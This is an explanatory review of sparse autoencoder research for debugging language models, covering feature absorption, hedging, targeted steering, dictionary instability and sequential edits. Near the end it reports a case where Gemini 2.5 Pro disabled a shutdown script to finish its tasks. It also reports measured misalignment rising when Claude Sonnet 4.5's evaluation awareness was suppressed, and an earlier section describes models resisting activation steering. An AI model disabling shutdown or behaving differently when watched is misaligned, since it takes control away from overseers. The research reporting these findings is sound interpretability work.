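Absorption happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe an example from an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could identify that word's first letter. Feature 1085, which represents the word "short", activated instead.

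To find out which feature encoded the spelling, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of a word. They measured the score of the right letter minus the average score of the other letters, then removed features one at a time. For "short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on this difference.

They also trained a linear probe to find a direction for "starts with S" from labeled examples. Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much of the spelling:

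5 × 0.12 = 1 × 0.6

After the researchers took the probe's direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of the feature no longer affected spelling, so the feature's small overlap with the probe had carried the spelling information.

The sparsity penalty is lower if the SAE keeps its general "starts with S" feature inactive on the word "short" and uses the "short" feature to represent both properties. Suppose the two properties have directions of length 1 at right angles. If the SAE uses a feature for each, both with an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ. If one feature with an activation of 1 adds both directions, its decoder direction has length √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Because "short" always starts with S, the reconstruction is equally good either way.

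A small artificial experiment supports this explanation. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four known directions at right angles to each other and trained an SAE with four features on them. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the first concept's feature absorbed the second's direction. Since the directions in the data didn't overlap, this coupling came entirely from the SAE.

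Researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features or stronger sparsity. Spelling is unusually easy to study because every word has a known first letter, whereas nobody can list every case of flattery. If a "praise for poems" feature had absorbed part of a general flattery feature, the model would still flatter poets as much as before when the general feature was removed. Removing the poetry feature would remove some flattery, but also the subject of poetry. An engineer can test for absorption by training a probe on the general concept and looking for cases that the probe detects but the feature misses.

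Splitting occurs when several features divide a concept between them. In an SAE for Gemma's first layer, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Together, the two predicted the first letter much better than either did alone. This kind of splitting is less troublesome than absorption, because both parts are easy to find and an engineer can edit them together. But an engineer who edits only one may wrongly assume that the whole concept has changed.

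*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from the possibility that a model stores a concept in a space of several dimensions, such as a plane, rather than along a single direction. An ordinary SAE can then split the concept into many features that each capture only part of it, even if the reconstruction is accurate. The paper proposes giving each feature a small space instead of one decoder direction, and selecting these spaces as groups. An engineer could then edit the concept as a unit, but would need more than a single strength setting to choose how to move within the space.

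### Features that usually occur together

When an SAE has too few features to give every concept its own, it can also mix concepts that often occur together into one feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this fault hedging.

Suppose an SAE has one feature to spend on two concepts, A and B. B occurs in a fifth of the cases where A occurs, and never without A. Let the feature add A plus c units of B each time. With directions of length 1 at right angles, the squared error is c² when A occurs alone and (1 − c)² when both occur. The average is

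0.8c² + 0.2(1 − c)²

A pure feature for A includes no B (c = 0) and has an average error of 0.2. The error is lowest, at 0.16, when the feature includes 0.2 units of B for each unit of A (c = 0.2). The SAE therefore has a lower error if it includes some of B every time, and an engineer who adds 10 units of "A" will also add 2 units of B.

When the researchers trained an SAE with one feature on artificial data of this kind, the feature learned about a quarter as much of B as of A. If B was less likely when A was present, the feature learned a negative amount of B, so turning up A would turn down B. If the two concepts were independent, the feature learned only A.

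Researchers measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to an existing dictionary and training it further, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old feature had been hedging, the new features should take over the part that did not belong to it, and its decoder direction should move along theirs by more than chance predicts. In Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, hedging fell as the dictionary grew but never reached zero.

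Making a dictionary larger therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption by training small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Those subsets behave like small SAEs, so hedging increases. Adjusting each subset's weight in the loss improved the balance, but both faults remained.

Separate features can also be active together more often than chance predicts. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE features were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters, which were smaller and rarer in larger SAEs. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke takes this as a sign that the clusters come mainly from small SAEs with coarse features. The data came from GPT-2-small, so larger models may differ. Features in a cluster sometimes expressed a meaning jointly, and changing only one could produce a combination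 that rarely occurs in the model.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives a further reason to consider groups of features. The researchers changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and compared the sets of active features. How much the sets differed did not match how much people felt the meaning had changed. Features combined like independent items in a bag on artificial data but not on natural text, so an engineer can't assume that replacing one concept in a sentence will replace one feature and leave the rest alone.

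### What later layers do with an edit

Even a perfect dictionary with no overlaps would leave some couplings, because later layers combine features nonlinearly. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(A + B − 3), where A and B are the activations of two features. If A and B are both 2, the output is 1, and removing A reduces it to 0. If A is 2 and B is 0, the output is already 0, and removing A changes nothing. So the effect of editing A depends on B, even if the two features' directions are at right angles.

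Coupling between features within the model helps explain why removing a feature rarely had a consistent effect in Hoang and colleagues' experiment, although the edit was always in the same direction. Engineers can detect this coupling by editing two features separately and then together. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, a later part of the model is combining them.

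Later computation can also counteract an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the user's question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while they turned up a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

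Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and 3.8% of all its steered answers improved after a restart. The four smaller models' answers improved after a restart less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. With dense directions, the large model's answers improved after a restart 3.6% of the time, so the effect does not depend on SAE features.

Much of the recovery seems to come from the text the model has already written. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. But the text did not explain all of the recovery, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a correction than when it was given an on-topic opening of the same length.

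The team also found 26 features whose activation differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting them all to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not reduce restarts. These features therefore contribute to the recovery, but most recoveries still occurred without them.

Such recoveries are rare, and the judge counted only those in which the model openly started again. The steering was also meant to derail the answer, whereas a repair is meant to improve it. But an instruction to get back on track when going off-topic raised the rate of restarts to 31.7%. A prompt of this kind may therefore counteract a developer's attempt to repair the model's behavior by steering.

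### Steering vectors that target chosen features

If a feature's decoder direction moves other things as well, an engineer can look for a different direction that has the intended effect with fewer others. Chalnev and colleagues' method, SAE-targeted steering, uses the SAE to measure what edits do. It has three steps:

1. Steer Gemma 2 2B with each of 50,000 directions taken from a large SAE, choosing strengths that worsen the model's predictions by a fixed amount. Feed the resulting text back through the unsteered model and record how much the average activation of each of 16,384 features has changed.
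2. Fit a linear formula that predicts these changes from the steering vector.
3. Use the formula to build a new vector that raises the chosen feature.

The formula is

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector and ŷ the predicted change in every feature. M is a table of learned weights, and b is the part of the change that is the same for every vector. The column Mⱼ contains the weights for feature j, so it points in the direction that raises this feature fastest. The new vector is

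s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The subtraction counteracts the general changes that steering in any direction tends to cause. The measurements come from finished text, so they include the average influence of later layers, which a comparison of decoder directions would miss.

The researchers tested the vectors on nine subjects, including weddings, London and anger. GPT-4o-mini graded short continuations of "I think" on how well they matched the subject and on coherence. The score is the product of the two grades, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows each method's average score over the nine subjects, using the best strength for each method and subject.

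| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Dense steering | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.360 | 0.338 |

In the smaller model, the new vectors were best on seven of the nine subjects. London improved most, from 0.006 with the decoder direction to 0.538. The advantage was less consistent in the larger model, where dense steering did better on four subjects and about equally well on a fifth.

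A vector solved directly from the formula to raise one feature and leave all the others unchanged averaged only 0.120 in the smaller model, slightly below the plain decoder direction. Holding every other feature still may prevent the intended change as well, since a wedding can hardly come up without ceremonies, families and guests. Errors in the fitted formula could also explain the low score. Chalnev and colleagues think their simpler vector limits side effects indirectly, because they used lower strengths for directions that disturbed the model more.

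The scores show that the vectors make the model write about a subject more fluently, but the scores do not measure effects on unrelated abilities or opinions. The subtracted part also made the model mention more names, which the researchers suspect may have led the judge to rate the text as more coherent. The method can target only features in the SAE used to measure the effects, and the tests used base models instead of assistants. We therefore don't know whether the method would have raised Claude's anti-abortion answers without changing its answers on immigration.

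Morise designs vectors from how often features are active, which avoids generating text for thousands of edits. For each feature, he compares the share of tokens on which it is active in two sets of text, p and q:

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H measures uncertainty, ranging from 0 when a feature is always or never active to 1 bit when it is active half the time. If a feature is active on 50% of tokens in one set and 10% in the other, j is about 0.15 bits. If the shares are equal, j is 0. Adding j over all features gives a distance between the two sets.

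The method estimates how a steering vector would change these shares. It adds features to the vector one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the model closest to the target text. To keep the writing natural and prevent unstable solutions, it rejects any feature that would move the model too far from a broader set of text.

Morise tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with seven kinds of question. Its success rate was above 90% on four kinds, and it beat an earlier SAE-based method on every kind except questions about scope. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the limit. Stronger steering still made the writing less fluent. Staying close to ordinary text also does not guarantee that unrelated behavior remains the same, since a model can give a different opinion on immigration in ordinary prose.

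## Whether features stay the same across dictionaries and model versions

Debugging a deployed model can take months, and engineers need to be able to refer to the same feature throughout. But a feature is identified by a number, such as 31164353, that applies to only one dictionary. If the developer trains a new dictionary or releases a new model, engineers have to search for the corresponding feature, and there may not be one.

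### Retraining from another random start

SAE training begins with random weights. If features were fixed parts of the model, two runs that differed only in those starting weights should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs of about 32,000 features each on the same text in the same order, then paired up the most similar features. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both produced that pairing, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

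Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, so an engineer investigating faulty legal citations could find a useful feature in one dictionary and no close match in the other.

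Agreement between SAEs fell when Paulo and Belrose used more features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher among ReLU SAEs than among TopK SAEs. These differences may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that training was robust across two random starts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this average combines a majority that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing stable features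 damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in how often they were active.

The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run, although the SAEs divided that region differently. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets cover the whole region, but the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no features match under the 0.7 rule. An engineer could still recover (1, 0, 0) by adding two-thirds of each of the second SAE's first two directions and subtracting a third of its last. So when a feature seems to have vanished, it is worth looking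 for a combination of new features as well as a single replacement.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The method requires several training runs, and the evidence comes from a small model.

If the model doesn't change, an engineer can keep using the old dictionary, and a saved decoder direction will work as before. Diagnosis depends more on the SAE's random initialization, because a colleague using another dictionary might attribute the same fault to a different feature. Repeating the search with a second SAE would reveal such a disagreement.

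### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A larger dictionary can contain features that a smaller one lacks, along with others that mostly duplicate what the smaller one has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested for this by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. An added feature that lowers the reconstruction error carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises it mostly duplicates information already there. In GPT-2, a similarity of about 0.7 to the closest feature in the smaller SAE separated the two cases fairly well. By that rule, 657 of the features in a dictionary of 1,536 were missing from one of 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

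Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A large dictionary can have one feature for each of the nine combinations, and the sparsity penalty favors this because only one feature is then active at a time. An engineer who wants to remove "blue" must edit one feature in the small dictionary but three in the large one.

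To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

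Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. In debugging, then, even the number of features behind a fault depends partly on the dictionary.

### Comparison with random directions

Features could differ between dictionaries and still be useful, as long as training finds better features than chance would. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most frequent directions, which suggests that SAEs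 would be less useful for tracing rare faults.

The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while restricting what they could learn. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The results were close to those of ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
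| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test checks, for example, whether one can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. If an ordinary SAE passes this test, that is weak evidence that it has found the units the model itself uses.

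The restriction still leaves the decoder directions plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder had no such restriction. When the researchers fixed the decoder directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance rebuilt fell to 0.58. Training the directions therefore helps, but a score of about 0.6 with random directions is worryingly high.

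Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". An engineer can use their method as a control by repeating the search and edit with a dictionary of fixed random directions. If the repair works equally well, the original feature's label does little to explain why the original repair worked.

### Faults that no feature describes

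Any dictionary leaves some of the activation undescribed. If the activations at a layer have a total variance of 100 and the SAE reconstructs 85% of it, the remaining 15 could contain a signal with a typical size of √15, or about 3.9. SAE training gives no extra weight to signals that are important to the model's behavior, so this signal could determine whether the model flatters someone and still have no feature.

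Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe two replacements that engineers could use to look for this problem. Let x be the activation, x̂ the SAE's rebuilt version and m the average of x̂ over the relevant prompts. The first replaces x with x̂, so later layers receive only what the features describe. The second replaces x with

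m + (x − x̂)

so the reconstruction error stays but the features no longer vary with the prompt. If the fault disappears after the first replacement and persists after the second, its cause probably lies in the reconstruction error, and editing features at that layer is unlikely to help. Both replacements disturb the model, so the result may be less clear in practice.

Makelov and colleagues applied these tests to a simple task. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One part of the model uses both names, and removing the information about either name changed the output by about the same amount. But across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned many clear features for names in Mary's position and few for names in John's. The signal for Mary's position was slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank it, more features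 appeared for names in John's position. An engineer investigating why a model confuses two people could find features for only one of them.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar loss when they trained linear probes to detect harmful requests. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, probes using the SAE's reconstructed activations did significantly worse than probes using the original activations. The SAE had discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

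### Dictionaries trained for one task

A dictionary trained only on examples of the faulty task might miss less. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on sentences like the one about Mary and John with SAEs trained on general web text. They tried to change the model's stored information about a sentence, such as which name came first, by swapping a few features. With the task-specific SAEs, swapping two to six features was enough to change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name of the recipient. The general SAEs often needed 32 or more features, and the edits sometimes replaced nearly all of the SAE's reconstruction. The general SAEs gave no better control than task-specific SAEs with random decoder directions.

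The general SAEs contained many features that were easy to interpret in terms of the task, so interpretable features did not guarantee control over the model. However, the researchers had not tuned either kind of SAE thoroughly, and newer designs might do better.

A method that didn't use an SAE beat both. The researchers averaged the activations for each name and each word order, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction for each. Swapping these directions gave the intended answer more than 80% of the time. The method requires labels for everything the engineer wants to change, but an engineer with enough examples to train a task-specific SAE may well have those labels. The case for a general dictionary is therefore strongest when nobody yet knows what to label.

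### After the model changes

Developers usually fine-tune a base model into an assistant and then keep updating it. A dictionary trained before fine-tuning can remain useful afterward. OpenAI, for example, used an SAE trained on the base model to find the toxic persona feature in versions of GPT-4o. But the older dictionary may miss what the new training added.

DeepMind trained its public SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without the model's replies. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on real conversations and also continued training existing ones. Both methods improved detection of harmful requests by about the same amount. Continued training closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and linear probes on the original activations. The team recommends starting with an SAE trained on general text and fine-tuning it on some chat data,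 which is easier than training a new one.

This also lets an engineer trace each feature between dictionaries, because feature 500 in the new dictionary began as feature 500 in the old one, though its meaning may have changed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that further training moved some of their stable features towards less reproducible directions, so an engineer should compare the old and new directions and recheck the labels.

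Two dictionaries can also look more alike than they are because they were trained from the same random initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind used the same initialization for every SAE in its Gemma collection, and they suspect that this explains some reported matches between features in neighboring layers. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions often stay close to their initial values during training.

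If the developer trains a new base model from scratch, the old directions no longer apply, and the new activation vectors may even have a different length. The engineer then has to train another SAE and search again using the original examples of the fault. A repair built into the weights also needs checking after further training. With BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned during such training even though the blocked features stayed suppressed.

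### A thousand edits in a row

A deployed model will accumulate repairs over time. If an operator adds many steering vectors at once, their combined size grows even when they point in unrelated directions. One hundred vectors of length 5 at right angles to one another have a combined length of 5 × √100 = 50, ten times that of a single edit. Large changes to activations tend to damage a model's output. Edits that respond only to particular inputs avoid most of this accumulation.

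Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, tested up to 3,000 successive edits of this kind. They used transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input by way of sparse features. Each edit changes one fact, such as a person's native language, in four steps:

1. Build an attribution graph for the old answer and select the features that are active on the last token of the person's name.
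2. Adjust copies of those features' decoder directions until the model gives the new answer.
3. Store the adjusted copies outside the model, together with the list of selected features.
4. Select features in the same way for each new prompt, and apply a stored edit if the two lists are similar enough.

The similarity is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a stored list has 100 features, a new prompt's list has 80, and they share 50, the similarity is 50 / 130, or 0.38. This exceeds the threshold of 0.25, so the software applies the edit.

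The result depended on which features the lists included. With all the features in the graph, the average similarity in Qwen3 8B was lower between two phrasings of the same fact (0.258) than between different facts (0.297), because prompts about different people's languages share features for language in general. With only the features active at the end of the name, the averages were 0.594 for the same fact and 0.162 for different facts.

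These are the results for Gemma 2 2B after 1,000 edits on CounterFact, a standard set of invented changes to facts:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| MELO (edits stored outside the weights) | 69.9% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| GRACE (edits stored outside the weights) | 100% | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| AlphaEdit (changes the weights) | 55.4% | 18.4% | 32.6% |
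| MEMIT (changes the weights) | 5.0% | 2.8% | 4.4% |

SCAN also preserved the model's scores on six general benchmarks through 3,000 edits, while MEMIT's fell towards zero after 2,000. Part of this stability comes from leaving the weights unchanged, which would help even without sparse features. The comparison with GRACE is better evidence about the features themselves, because GRACE also keeps its edits separate but almost never matched a rephrased prompt, while SCAN, which matches by features, usually did.

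CounterFact tests for side effects using the same kind of question about a different person. It does not show whether changing a person's native language also changes what the model says about their birthplace, which is plausible because SCAN relies on features at the end of the name. Faults such as flattery are not tied to a name that could trigger the repair. The results are encouraging for lists of factual corrections, but they give little idea of how a hundred repairs to a model's manner or judgment would interact.

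### What an operator needs

Keeping feature edits in service requires more than the edits themselves:

- **Access to activations.** The operator must be able to read and change the model's activations as it runs. A customer who only sends prompts to another company's model cannot do this unless the provider offers it.
- **Computing power for each answer.** Adding a fixed direction costs almost nothing. Running the whole encoder of an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B takes about 537 million multiplications per token, or roughly 7% of what the model itself needs. SCAN has to build an attribution graph for every prompt, which requires gradients as well.
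- **Memory.** The encoder and decoder of that SAE hold about 1.07 billion numbers, more than an eighth as many as the model, and they cover only one layer.
- **Training time.** Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-center chip for each SAE. At that rate, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take about 312 hours, and a frontier model would need far more.
- **Records and tests.** The operator should save each edit's direction, layer, strength and model version, along with the prompts that exposed the fault. After every model update, someone has to rerun those prompts and the tests for side effects, and often choose a new strength.

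The testing is likely to be the most demanding recurring task, because it grows with the number of repairs. Prompts and fine-tuning also need retesting after an update, but neither requires maintaining a dictionary.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

These drawbacks would be easier to justify if SAEs regularly outperformed simpler tools. DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, and Smith and colleagues studied harmful requests partly to test whether that work was worthwhile. They expected a classifier that used only a few features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer irrelevant patterns to use.

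Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreak attempts that were not in their training data. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

The SAEs did help the team debug its data, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. The team corrected these differences, which may have improved the linear probes' results, since the probes might otherwise have learned the same accidental cues. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such cues about as well. Smith and colleagues remained hopeful about SAEs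 for "exploratory debugging of mysterious failures", where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

In December 2025, Nanda wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would instead choose practical problems and try the simplest methods first. The team regretted spending much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately without learning whether this made the SAEs more useful.

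*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a debugging case that needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers found confusion in its written reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown did, it always complied. In another case, suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%, and SAE features did no better than ordinary steering.

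Some readers objected that judging research by short-term tasks could steer people away from fundamental discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing such discoveries. Its evidence is more relevant to current debugging, where it supports trying prompts and probes first and turning to SAEs if the cause remains unclear.

### Returning to neurons

Another response is to study the model's own neurons instead of a separate dictionary. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It would remove several of the problems above, because neurons do not depend on an SAE's random initialization, and the neurons in an MLP account for its output with no reconstruction error. After fine-tuning, an engineer can look up the same neuron by its position, although its function may have changed.

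The hypothesis contradicts what many researchers believed. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most lenient measure. He now estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

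Cammarata's other main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model whose confusing neurons helped make superposition the standard explanation. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100% of them became interpretable. He then varied the model's size by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the neurons combining unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

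Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to have unrelated functions only because they develop new functions by extending old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. Knowing the history makes the neuron easier to understand but not safer to edit, since switching it off to change how the model discusses home repairs could also affect other words that contain "iy".

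The percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single function, and Cammarata warns against relying on them too heavily. Korznikov and colleagues give another reason for caution, since their partly random dictionaries also had features that were easy to label. When Marks and colleagues repaired a biased classifier, neurons did much worse than SAE features, which is direct evidence against using neurons for debugging. But the classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small and old model, so the result may not hold for Qwen3-32B. Repeating the repair on a modern model with both neurons and SAE features would be a fairer test than counting how many of each a person can label.
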